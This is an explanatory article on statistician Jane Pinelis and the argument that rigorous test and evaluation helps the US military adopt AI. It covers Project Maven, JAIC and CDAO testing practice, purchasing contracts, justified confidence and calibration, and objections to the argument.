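# Jane Pinelis on whether rigorous AI testing slows or speeds military adoption

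## Who Jane Pinelis is and how the military tests AI

Jane Pinelis is a statistician who led the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) for Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI project, and then for the central AI offices of the US Department of Defense. Her work bears on whether testing delays a military AI system or gets it used sooner. Pinelis has argued in public that rigorous testing helps the armed forces adopt AI, because commanders will not use a system they have no good reason to trust. The department, in her phrase, "does not need to be fastest", and it will not use untested systems. Her colleague Jon Elliott (2022), in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*, put the same phrase on a slide and added that the department should develop "fast enough and better". People around Pinelis make the stronger claim, that testing speeds up deployment, more often than she does.

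Pinelis holds a doctorate in statistics from the University of Michigan, and her specialties include the design of experiments and causal inference, according to AIAA, the American aerospace engineers' society. She spent most of her career in operational testing, which puts a system in front of real users in realistic conditions. At the Marine Corps' operational test organization, she led the design and analysis of a widely publicized 2014–2015 experiment on the effects of integrating women into combat units. The Secretary of Defense had already told the services to plan to open combat jobs to women from January 2016, and the Marine Corps wanted the research to support its own recommendation, so people with a political stake in the result were bound to scrutinize her method.

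Pinelis then managed a team of scientists at the Institute for Defense Analyses who supported the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The office has independently overseen the operational testing of major military systems since 1983.

Pinelis's first AI testing post was at Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to help troops extract information from images with machine learning. As Maven's first test director, she directed the testing of models for computer vision, translation, facial recognition and language processing, and her team used the test results to advise Maven's leaders on which models to field. In January 2020 she joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's central AI office, as its first chief of test and evaluation, and in January 2022 she became its chief of AI assurance. Edwards (2024) reported both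 appointments in *Jane Pinelis Promoted to JAIC Chief of AI Assurance*, a notice that is dated June 2024 but advertises a February 2022 conference as upcoming.

AI assurance means giving a particular audience arguments and evidence that a system meets its requirements and that people will use it ethically. Pinelis's job covered both testing and "responsible AI", the Pentagon's practices for applying its AI ethics principles. In 2022 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the JAIC, and she kept the assurance post. According to Elliott's slides, the CDAO's mission is to accelerate the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. Unlike an outside inspector such as DOT&E, her testers therefore worked inside an office whose purpose was to get AI into use.

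Pinelis had left the CDAO by December 2024, when the Canadian CDA Institute (2024) published a biography of her. An undated profile from CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists her current post as chief AI engineer of the Applied Information Sciences Branch at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which she had also worked for during her Maven years. An undated entry in The Org, a business directory, is headed "Chief Scientist, Special Operations", but its text describes her as chief AI engineer.

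### Developmental and operational testing

Test and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and judging whether that is good enough for its intended use. The Pentagon divides this work into two kinds of testing, with different people in charge of each.

The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, defines developmental testing in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) as comparing a system, or its components, with its requirements and specifications. This testing happens while engineers are still building the system. Contractors do some of it, and the military services' test centers do the rest, working closely with the offices that run the programs. An official under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees it.

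Operational testing is supposed to establish whether a finished system helps its users accomplish a mission. US law defines it as a field test "under realistic operational conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users". Each service has an operational test organization independent of the programs it tests. DOT&E sets policy for these organizations, monitors their tests, and gives its own assessments to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In 2023, the Pentagon's oversight list for testing included about 270 programs.

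A system can do well in one kind of testing and badly in the other. Software that finds 95 percent of the vehicles in a set of photographs may meet its specification and still be useless to an analyst if the alerts arrive a minute late.

Testers do not decide whether to field a system (deliver it to military units). At Maven, Pinelis's team made recommendations to the project's leaders, who made the decisions. On a major program, developmental and early operational test results go to the acquisition officials who decide whether to start production. Those officials' freedom has limits. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional sequence for aircraft. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers, and one that fails operational testing goes back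 to developmental testing. It is cleared for the field only after it passes both.

### One model from training to use

When a program office wants a model to pick out vehicles in drone video, delays can start before training begins. A military sponsor normally writes a formal requirement with fixed performance figures, and testers later hold the system to them. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) warned that handling AI requirements like hardware requirements was likely to cause unnecessary delays. A program might discard a model that did better than expected in testing because it missed a narrowly written figure. Maven's staff avoided this problem by searching the Pentagon's databases for existing requirements that asked for help with drone video and matching commercial image-recognition software to them.

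Developers then train the model on images in which people have marked the vehicles, and set aside other marked images for testing. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) stresses that every later step depends on how well those images represent the places where the model will work. If they all show desert roads in clear weather, an analyst watching a snowbound port can learn very little from a high score.

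The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divides the testing of such a model into four layers, starting with the model on its own. For this layer, testers use a test harness, software that feeds the held-back images to each vendor's model and scores the output. Pinelis's team at the JAIC had bought one by May 2020 for a logistics project and used it to support recommendations on fielding. The National Academies reported that on Maven, a developer's evaluation system cut the time needed to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours. A better test saved that time, and the model was still tested. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from industry presentations to the committee and covers only the scoring of a model's accuracy in isolation.

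A good score does not show how the model will behave on a real workstation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations. So in the systems-integration layer of testing, engineers install the model in the system that analysts use, and testers check whether it runs reliably, exchanges data with other software and resists intrusion.

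Before the model can go onto a government network, it also needs a separate authority to operate, which requires security officials to certify that the system is safe to connect. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say a single authorization takes twelve to eighteen months. The review does not test whether the model can find a truck. But a unit waiting for its software has little reason to distinguish the security review from testing, and some complaints about slow testing may really be about the security review.

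The remaining two layers involve people. In the first, analysts try the model out, and testers watch for those who accept its every suggestion and those who ignore it. The second is operational testing, which uses representative missions against a realistic adversary. One of the National Academies committee's measures of success is whether the analyst and the model together do better than the analyst alone, the model alone or the previous version of the pair. The committee also noted that early AI models often perform worse at first than the non-AI systems they are meant to replace. A program that leaves its analysts out until operational testing learns of poor performance only after it has paid for all the integration work.

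Testing continues after the unit receives the model. If the unit moves from desert to forest, or the adversary changes its camouflage, the model becomes less accurate. Developers then retrain it on new images, and the new version needs testing too. The committee expected most later versions to need shorter tests, depending on how much had changed. But for systems that can lead directly to lethal effects, it agreed with DOT&E that every substantive update needs an operational test before release. Much of the delay at this stage comes from problems getting usable data rather than from testing. The drone may not record its video in a form that developers can use, and a forward base may lack the bandwidth to send the data home.

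### Why testing had a reputation for delay

Testing got its reputation for delaying programs from aircraft, ships and missiles. Developmental and operational testing were traditionally separate phases, and the final operational assessments came late, sometimes years after officials had set the requirements. The Defense Science Board described how adversaries improve their weapons in the meantime, so operational testers end up measuring a system against conditions that were never in its specification. A failure at that point means redesign and another round of tests, so a program manager may naturally blame the test for the delay. But often the flaw was in the design all along, and an earlier test could have caught it while it was still cheap to fix.

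The test ranges and procedures were also designed for systems that didn't change. According to Federal News Network's account of the National Academies study, the Air Force's test infrastructure exists to test physical weapons at defined points before fielding. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who was the JAIC's first director, contrasted older military software with AI in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The older software arrived in "blocks" every couple of years, which left time for each stage of testing. AI updates, Shanahan said, "may be happening in hours and days". If a model changes every week, the results of a full test sequence will always apply to a version that is no longer in use.

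For years the military had no common rules to help settle how much AI testing was enough. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that DOT&E had not yet published department-wide guidance on testing AI. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, took effect on December 9, 2024, five months before the Secretary of Defense cut DOT&E's staff roughly in half. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February, when Maven was more than seven years old.

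The Defense Science Board's task was to find ways to speed up testing, and it mainly recommended testing continuously, from early technology work through training and operations. It took the idea partly from industry, where companies test early and tolerate failures. The Board reported that advocates of this approach credit it with much faster development, but the Board did not measure the effect on weapons programs.

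Maven moved fast and largely outside the normal acquisition process. According to Defense One's *Project Maven Shows Need for Better Acquisition Policies, DOD Watchdog Finds* (2022), the Pentagon's inspector general later concluded that the lack of a formal process for documenting Maven's metrics and procedures could hold back its growth.

### Fielding and adoption

Fielding a system means delivering it to a unit, while adoption means that the people in the unit use it in their work. The Pentagon's formal milestones record something close to fielding. A program reaches "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit is able to employ the system effectively, whether or not the unit goes on to do so. Most of the dispute about testing is over whether units will use the systems they receive. Dropping a test will usually bring the delivery date forward, but it doesn't help adoption if an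 analyst opens the new software twice, sees it label a bus as a missile launcher, and goes back to the old way of working.

An experiment by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, shows how much results in simulation can differ from results in flight. The National Academies' *Introduction* (2023) recounts a simulated contest in which an AI agent beat a seasoned F-16 pilot five to nothing. The agency later put its dogfighting software into a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of CNAS told the audience at Shanahan's talk that the novel maneuvers that had excited people in simulation made the test pilots shut the software down. He advised bringing operators into development and testing much earlier. The test found the problem before any squadron had the aircraft, which is considerably cheaper than finding it afterwards.

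The National Academies committee wrote more generally that AI has a harder time winning acceptance in the military and among the public without the kind of testing that has guided flight for seventy years. Kane and Chaudhry go further and warn that systems that operators do not trust "get bypassed in the field". Both are informed judgments, but neither source gives a count of systems that units refused to use. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

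The article by Pinelis and her colleagues includes the fact that is hardest to reconcile with the argument. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and no newer figures are public. Yet US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude model running inside it, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day strike campaign. The system may have improved a good deal since 2024, but commanders adopted it on a large scale without any public evidence that it had, so weak evidence does not reliably keep a system out of use. Pinelis and her colleagues therefore aim for what they call justified confidence, which is trust that matches the evidence about where a system works and where it fails.

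## Pinelis's case for testing at the JAIC, 2020 to 2021

When Pinelis became the JAIC's head of testing in January 2020, the center was under pressure to get AI to troops quickly. It had started by building AI products and promoting their adoption. Its second phase included accelerating adoption across all of the military's warfighting work, according to Federal News Network's *JAIC driving more AI capabilities to where DoD needs them* (2021). By early 2021 the center was building less itself and doing more to prepare the rest of the Defense Department for AI. Nand Mulchandani, its chief technology officer, called it "an enabling agency" in Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

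Defense leaders cited competition with China as a reason to hurry, though they differed on how close the race was. "The U.S. is still ahead compared to China," Mulchandani said in the Washington Examiner's *‘We must stay ahead’*, adding that the question was how to adopt commercial AI quickly. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was gloomier in April 2021, when he told reporters at a briefing with JAIC director Michael Groen that America's technical lead was "under severe threat" from China, according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, called China the department's "pacing challenge" that June, according to the JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021). In the same speech, Hicks said that operators "must trust the outcomes of AI systems" and asked for AI that was "safe, ethical, and deployed at the speed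 of relevance", as Popular Science's *How do you make AI trustworthy?* reported.

Pinelis appeared before the Pentagon press twice in this period. On September 10, 2020, she briefed reporters alongside Mulchandani, then the acting director, and answered questions, according to a photo caption by Lynchard in *DoD Joint Artificial Intelligence Center press briefing* (2021). The Department of Defense's official write-up, *Artificial Intelligence Community Growing, Transitioning* (2020), quotes only Mulchandani, who wanted to deliver AI to troops "with confidence that the systems will work". On June 24, 2021, she joined Groen and Alka Patel, the JAIC's chief of responsible AI, for an hour-long news conference, which DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, posted as *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Holds News Conference* (2021). Defense Daily's report on the conference quotes Groen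 on using AI to help commanders make decisions but does not quote Pinelis.

At a federal technology conference in August 2020, Pinelis asked for "testing at the speed of relevance" and said that testers must not take "so long that the system becomes irrelevant to the warfighter" (MeriTalk, 2020). She explained that JAIC testers sat on the product team and worked through version after version "until the product is good enough". She thus accepted that testing can delay a system, and thought testers should organize their work to prevent it.

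### The report that promised faster deployment

*Building Trust Through Testing*, an October 5, 2020 report by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz, claims outright that better testing accelerates deployment. Flournoy had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy and Haines a deputy national security adviser. Chefitz worked at WestExec Advisors, the consulting firm Flournoy co-founded, which released the report. CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and technology, summarized the report as arguing that robust testing is crucial to increasing trust in AI systems and "consequently, accelerating the deployment" of them.

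The argument holds only if testing raises trust and that trust brings deployment forward by more time than the tests take. The authors did not expect the Pentagon's existing tests to do this. Flournoy said at the launch that the department's testing enterprise was poorly suited to AI, according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*. The promised acceleration therefore depended on reforming the testing rather than doing more of it.

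The report proposed a coordinating team under the deputy secretary of defense, with members from across the services. The team would mostly research testing but also assess particular models. The authors wanted a testing framework that varied with the risk of the system. They also asked Congress for new budget authority to let the department buy testing tools from private companies, because existing rules were too rigid. Flournoy also called for red-teaming, in which testers play the adversary and try to poison a system's data or make it malfunction.

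Pinelis took part in the launch panel on October 6 but did not write the report. She described a fear within the department that testing could be a "bottleneck" to AI progress. Flournoy and others on the panel shared the concern, according to CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively on AI*, and warned that the United States could lose its technical advantage if it failed to balance thorough testing against speed. This warning is awkward coming from Flournoy, the report's lead author, because there would be much less to balance if testing reliably sped up deployment.

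Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) records that the grant-maker recommended a $540,000 contract to produce and distribute the report, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. A funder worried about AI risk has an interest in persuading the military that careful testing will also make it faster. That interest is a reason to ask for evidence of time saved, though it does not make the argument wrong. JAIC officials gave interviews for the report, so where it resembles Pinelis's views, either may have influenced the other.

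### "Fast enough and better"

Pinelis made her case most fully in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD* (Pinelis 2021), an online talk she gave on October 29, 2021, for the Systems Engineering Research Center, a Pentagon-sponsored university research center. On her first substantive slide, she called testing "an opportunity for asymmetric advantage in the AI arena", that is, an advantage a rival cannot easily match. She wrote on the same slide that the department "does not need to be fastest" and should develop "fast enough and better".

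This is a claim about useful capability. Suppose one country fields a target-recognition model in six months without noticing that it fails in snow. Another takes nine months, finds the problem, and fields a model that works in snow or comes with a warning not to use it there. On Pinelis's view, the second country may still have the advantage despite taking longer. Her argument doesn't require testing to shorten the schedule, so it makes a weaker claim than the Flournoy report's thesis and is easier to defend.

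The argument can still fail, because three months is too long if the war starts in month seven, so "fast enough" matters as much as "better". It also assumes that the rival tests less well, and her slides don't include a comparison with Chinese testing. She may have been thinking of the independent test organizations and ranges that the US military already had, but those were built for other kinds of weapons, and a large part of her talk was about how much they had to change.

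### Why AI is hard to test

Pinelis told her audience that the department would have to find its own solutions. Military tasks change as they unfold, success is hard to define or measure, and failures can be catastrophic. An air-defense unit can't learn the way a film-recommendation company can, by releasing a model, watching what customers do and correcting it the next day.

Testers can also cover only a fraction of the conditions in which a military AI system will operate. For example, if ten factors such as weather, season, altitude and camouflage affect whether a model recognizes a vehicle in drone imagery, and each factor has five settings, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one test a minute, testers would need more than 18 years to run them all.

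Engineers test most weapons in a sample of conditions and infer how they will perform in the rest. If a missile flies properly at 10,000 and 20,000 feet, physics gives them good reason to expect that it will at 15,000. Such inferences are much weaker for machine-learning models, because a small change in an image can produce a completely different answer. In her slide, Pinelis describes generalizing from AI test results as "difficult to impossible".

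Rare failures make testing even harder. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure before they can say, with 95 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Even that holds only if the trials resemble real use. Sequential test design, one line of research on Pinelis's list, uses the results so far to choose the next test, so testers can concentrate on the conditions where the model looks weakest. That saves trials, but testers can still miss conditions nobody thought to include.

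The last difficulty she raised was that testing has to continue "cradle-to-grave", from the first design work until the military retires the system. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, similarly said in its 2021 final report that AI would need "an entirely new type" of testing and that the services should make testing a continuous part of development, deployment and maintenance (quoted in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Continuous testing can bring the first delivery forward because some of the work happens afterwards, but the total amount of testing probably goes up.

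### How Pinelis proposed to make testing quicker

Program managers dread a late, decisive test, and Pinelis's answer was what she called tactical testing. Testers run smaller, more frequent tests that build toward the initial operational test, the main trial with real users. Each test stresses one aspect of the mission, and the series covers different environments and threats. For the drone model, one test might check only whether it finds vehicles under camouflage nets, and another whether it copes with a jammed data link. If the model misses the vehicles under nets, developers find out while they are still training it and can fix it without canceling a full exercise.

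The small tests need careful design because Pinelis's framework treats the decisions a system makes as its performance. It divides them into perceptual decisions, such as identifying an object; procedural decisions about how to carry out the task; and executive decisions, which set goals. Testers can score a perceptual decision against marked images, but an executive decision often has no single right answer, so they need a realistic scenario and people able to judge the choice. Small tests can also miss faults that appear only when everything happens at once. Pinelis keeps the main operational test, and its length will depend on how much of the earlier evidence still applies to the latest version of the model.

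A test harness saves time because a team that can load its model and test images into existing software doesn't have to write its own scoring program. The team can also rerun the same test whenever a vendor sends an update. The JAIC built its first harness for its logistics project and ran it on the Joint Common Foundation, the center's shared platform for developing AI. JAIC staff planned to extend it to other projects and eventually to testers throughout the department. By October 2021, the Air Force and Army research laboratories were also working on the harness. The harness can't supply good test images, so Pinelis listed a separate effort to provide test data.

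The JAIC was also short of testers and analysts and was trying to recruit more in 2020, while every program that wanted AI would need a test plan. Pinelis's team therefore wrote guidance to help non-experts produce "reasonable first passes" at parts of such a plan. With it, a tester who had spent a career on radios could draft most of the plan without waiting for one of the department's few AI specialists. The CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) later set the goal at an "80-90% solution" for testers with no AI expertise. That figure is not a measured result, and the remaining 10 to 20 percent could easily include the hardest questions. Pinelis expected these methods to spread through the whole department within about two years of her talk, but the department's manual on operational testing of AI took three years to appear.

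Since nobody can test everything, Pinelis also wanted systems to fail gracefully. A drone model that fails gracefully might mark an image as unclear and pass it to an analyst, while a worse one would confidently report a tank. The slides present graceful failure mainly as a way to keep testing safe. Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, who was on the October 2020 panel, pointed out that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a test range, and that engineers have to work out which failsafes to build in. Those failsafes directly affect the schedule because they let testers try difficult conditions earlier. But a system has to detect a problem before it can fail gracefully, and it is least likely to detect the failures that nobody foresaw, which Pinelis said would certainly occur.

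Her slides come closest to addressing adoption in a framework for testing how people and AI work together. The framework covers over-trust, which leads to misuse, and under-trust, which leads to disuse. It also has testers check whether users find a system useful and easy to operate. Such a test could show why analysts are ignoring an accurate model, and a better screen layout or more training might fix the problem.

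### A ready contract for buying tests

A program office that wanted an outside firm to test its model first had to hire one, which normally means writing a solicitation, judging proposals, and negotiating terms. The JAIC's remedy was a set of blanket purchase agreements. Under these, the government picks a group of firms and settles the general terms once, and offices then place orders with those firms.

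Pinelis explained the contract's purpose in February 2021, a day before the JAIC asked for bids. She discussed it together with a second contract, for checking whether an office's data was ready for AI. She said such contracts were one way to avoid the "valley of death", where promising technologies fail to go from prototype to funded program. They would "readily connect" companies that had the technology with the troops who needed it. This was the closest she came in these years to saying that her work would speed up delivery, and the time saved was in purchasing. She also called data readiness one of the biggest obstacles to fielding AI, so by her account much of the delay had little to do with how long tests took.

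*DoD Issues Potential $250M AI Evaluation Support Contract RFP* (Edwards, 2021) reported that the contract had a total ceiling of $249.5 million and that the JAIC expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements. In February 2022, the JAIC announced 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses. The services ranged from preparing data sets and building test harnesses to full operational tests, and C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s AI center awards contracts to 79 companies* also lists independent verification and user acceptance tests. Offices could place single orders of up to $15 million without special approval. The CDAO, which took over the contract, describes the firms as "vetted vendors" in a one-page guide and offers staff to help each office write its requirements, place the order and sort out intellectual property rights.

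The agreements themselves were slow to set up. The JAIC requested proposals on February 11, 2021, and in November it was still telling bidders to expect a decision the following month, according to the notices in HigherGov's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021). It awarded the agreements in January 2022, eleven months after the request. An office buying a single test would run a smaller competition, so each order probably saves less than eleven months, but the delay helps explain why an office would rather not start from nothing.

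How much time the contract saved depends on how many offices used it, and there is little public evidence of that. HigherGov's *Blanket Purchase Agreement W52P1J22A0073*, an undated database entry for the agreement with the AI company Scale AI, lists 0 percent of the $249 million ceiling as used. The figure may cover only Scale AI's orders, and commercial databases can miss spending. The entry also shows that the government extended the ordering period by a year, to January 2027.

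## Justified confidence as a reason to adopt AI, 2022 to 2024

By late 2021 Pinelis had a plan for making AI tests quicker, but test results help adoption only if they persuade somebody to use the system. She took on that problem in January 2022, when the JAIC put testing and responsible AI under one chief of AI assurance and gave her the post. A JAIC spokeswoman said the merger would help put the department's AI ethics principles into practice "through a robust assurance process", according to DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for ‘AI assurance’*. Testers would have to supply evidence that a system met a principle such as "reliable".

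The new office started small. Pinelis, who had announced in December that she was leaving as head of testing, took the assurance job part-time while working as chief AI engineer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The JAIC had not yet hired the heads of testing and responsible AI who would report to her. It had been looking for a responsible AI chief since October, after Alka Patel left.

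The JAIC was about to be absorbed into the CDAO. Washington Technology's *Pentagon adds new top AI role* (2021) reported, citing an internal memo, that the new office's chief would take over on February 1, 2022, report to the deputy secretary of defense, and also oversee the chief data officer and the Defense Digital Service. Pinelis kept both parts of her job at the CDAO, according to CSIS. Forbes interviewed her in 2022, while she was still at the JAIC, as one of several women leaders in AI, according to the University of Michigan's *PhD Alumni Dr. Yevgeniya (Jane) Pinelis Featured in Forbes*.

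Pinelis may have left government by August 2023, when she discussed AI assurance for an hour on the ChinaTalk podcast. The episode description in Metacast's *How Can the Pentagon Trust AI* (2023) lists her job at Johns Hopkins and only former posts at the Pentagon.

### Why "justified confidence" rather than trust

Pinelis prefers the term "justified confidence" to "trust" because people can measure and calibrate confidence. A commander may trust a system because of a slick demonstration, or distrust it because it performed badly once. Confidence is justified when it follows the evidence. If a model correctly identifies nine in ten vehicles over open desert, an analyst who expects that accuracy has justified confidence, while one who expects no errors has too much and one who has switched the model off has too little.

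The phrase "justified confidence" was in use before Pinelis took the assurance job. The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence has a chapter titled "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems," where a footnote traces the phrase to an international software engineering standard. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence," with stronger grounds needed the more people depend on a system. By that reasoning, software that sorts maintenance records needs much less testing than software that picks targets.

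The National Academies committee described how military aircrews accept a new aircraft because they trust its testers, who have earned that trust over decades, and then learn the aircraft's limits from warnings, simulators and flights. The committee thought AI users would have to build confidence more gradually and might lose it again when the task or the conditions changed.

Pinelis also said in a statement that warfighters, acquisition officials and foreign allies each need their own kind of evidence before they trust a system, DefenseScoop reported. She didn't list the evidence, but a model that finds vehicles in drone video can serve as an example. The warfighter wants to know whether it will work over a particular valley on a given night. The acquisition official wants to know whether it meets the contract and beats the competing product, while an ally may ask whether its own forces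 could lawfully act on the output. One accuracy score won't satisfy all three, so a program can pass its acquisition tests and still deliver software that its users have no reason to trust.

Testers can even calibrate a model image by image. Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained one method, conformal prediction, at a September 2022 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). Testers take a finished model and a set of labeled images that weren't used to train it. They score how badly the correct label for each image fits the model's output, then find the score that 95 percent of the images fall below. For each new image, the software lists every label that scores below that score. The analyst sees "truck or bus" instead of just "truck", and a long list means the prediction is uncertain.

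The list should contain the right label about 95 percent of the time if the new images resemble the old ones. Roth cautioned that this figure is only an average. If night images make up less than 5 percent of the total, the method can meet its guarantee even if the list omits the right label for every one of them. Calibrating day and night images separately is one remedy.

### The argument in steps

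Pinelis's case for adoption starts from the claim that commanders will not use what they do not trust. She states a version of this when she says that the department will not use untested systems. DefenseScoop also reported that she often spoke about testing as a way to gain operators' trust. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made a similar claim about AI systems that routinely fail or behave unpredictably: "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them". The Commission was describing systems that don't work, but her argument requires commanders to be just as reluctant to use working systems that nobody has shown to work, because those are the ones a good test result can get into use.

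Distrust is also only one reason people don't use software. Benjamin Harvey, who had overseen the integration of AI at the National Security Agency, told the National Academies workshop that analysts ignore a model unless its results are relevant, timely and actionable. Connecting a single model to the agency's existing software also took a great deal of time and money, and a better accuracy test wouldn't have solved either problem.

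Pinelis's emphasis on calibration suggests, though she does not say so explicitly, that evidence of where a system works lets commanders use it there. This fits a definition by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which the National Academies committee recommended to the Air Force. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it "to authorize its employment in specified contexts". Under this definition, a commander can approve a model for clear weather without approving it for snow.

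Finally, Pinelis says that early successes widen trust, which brings more adoption and more successes. She calls this a "virtuous cycle". The National Academies committee similarly expected good performance on low-risk tasks to make users more confident about riskier ones. But success on an easy task may be poor evidence about a hard one. A month of good daytime results doesn't justify using the model at night, so trust can easily spread faster than the evidence for it. To keep confidence justified, a unit must run a new test each time it extends the model's use, and those tests also take time.

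It is also an inference that the whole sequence gets AI into use sooner than skipping the tests would. This holds only if commanders would hesitate over untested AI for longer than the tests take.

### A worked example

The following example is invented. A model looks for enemy vehicles in drone video. It is right 90 percent of the time by day and 60 percent at night, and a unit would use it equally often in both. A right call is worth 1 point to the commander. A wrong call costs 4, perhaps because a patrol drives out to inspect a tractor. Leaving the model switched off scores 0. If *p* is the share of calls that are right, the expected value of a call is

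*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4.

This is positive only when *p* is above 80 percent.

Suppose the commander knows only the model's average accuracy, 75 percent. The expected value is then −0.25 per call, so the commander rejects the model. Now suppose testers report day and night separately, and each call has an expected value of +0.5 by day and −1 at night. The commander adopts the model for daytime use only, partly because the test showed how badly it performs at night. At 50 daytime calls a day, the unit gains 25 points daily from the same model the commander would otherwise have rejected.

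This test doesn't have to take long. If the model gets 90 of 100 daytime images right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 83 to 94 percent, entirely above the commander's threshold. If it gets 18 of 20 right, the score is still 90 percent, but the interval is about 70 to 97 percent, so the commander can't be sure the model meets the threshold. The images must resemble what the unit's drones will see, and finding them may take longer than scoring them.

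The benefit disappears if the commander would have used the model by day anyway, for example because the analysts had already noticed the mistakes at night. The unit then loses 1,500 points to a compulsory 60-day test and learns nothing useful from it.

A test can be well worth doing even when it reduces adoption. For a commander who would have used the model around the clock, testing delays adoption by 60 days and then cuts use in half. The unit is still better off, because it eventually gains 25 points a day, whereas without the test it would have lost 25 a day.

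Even a reluctant commander gains nothing from a six-month test if the campaign lasts three months.

### Objections to the argument

Some test results should lead the military to reject a system. If a wrong call in the example loses 19 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to 95 percent and the commander should reject the model by day as well. This complicates the case for testing as a way to speed up adoption, because testing does so only for systems that deserve to be adopted. The best reply is that adoption isn't a goal in itself. In June 2022 Pinelis told a Defense Department symposium that no system would ever be perfect but that anything given to troops must be "an asset and not a liability", according to GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022). An early rejection also frees money and people for a better system.

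Waiting can also do harm in war, and that harm won't show up in a test report. A unit under attack may be better off with an unproven detector than with none. One speaker told the National Academies committee that a system may perform so well that leaders have to field it without fully trusting it. The committee's answer was to "field to learn", which means that a qualified team tests the system rigorously enough away from the front, then users receive it and their feedback guides improvements. The committee still advised the Air Force to lean toward caution until it had more experience.

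At the National Academies workshop, Harvey proposed getting models to users sooner by giving an early version to a few of them, watching them use it for several weeks, and revising it before a wider release. Users would then trust the model because they had helped shape it. Aaron Luttman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that moving faster requires users to have more confidence at the start. Harvey's method probably suits intelligence analysts, who can ignore a bad suggestion, better than an air-defense crew with seconds to respond.

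Heather Frase of CSET suggested sorting AI products into tiers by risk and complexity, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. The department could then keep its slowest tests for the systems that most need them. Tiers wouldn't help much when a unit immediately needs a dangerous system. In that case, the commander has to weigh the risk of using it against the risk of going without.

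People also adopt systems that they trust too much, and an accurate test of such a system should reduce its use. Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech told the workshop about an experiment that gave people a better view of the information behind an AI system's suggestions. They performed better at the task and more readily recognized when the AI was wrong, but they trusted it less. This result is a problem for the claim that evidence builds trust, but less so for Pinelis, since justified confidence can go down as well as up. Paul Scharre of CNAS similarly wanted "well-calibrated trust", with operators trained in a system's limits and commanders aware of its risks before they authorize it. Early testing might still help adoption in the long run if it prevents a failure that would put users off altogether. But commanders' heavy use of Maven in 2026, despite its poor published accuracy, suggests that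 the military can adopt a system widely before such a failure happens.

Another objection, to the responsible AI half of Pinelis's job, is that an ethics review could hold up a program indefinitely if nobody can say what would count as passing. Pinelis conceded in 2020 that ethics requirements are hard to measure, though some are easier than others. The "governable" principle includes being able to shut a system down, which testers can check by pressing the switch. But the "responsible" principle asks people to exercise appropriate judgment, which a test harness can't score.

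In a statement that DefenseScoop published, Pinelis said assurance could combine test results with mathematical reasoning and "qualitative logical arguments". For example, a program might argue that its users will exercise proper judgment because they have trained on the model's known failures and an officer reviews every strike recommendation. An outsider can check whether the training took place and whether the officer has enough time for the reviews. Accepting such arguments lets a program finish its review without inventing a score for judgment. It also makes it easier for a program to explain away a weakness, so the reviewers need to be independent enough to reject such arguments.

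### How the CDAO answered the complaint that responsible AI is slow

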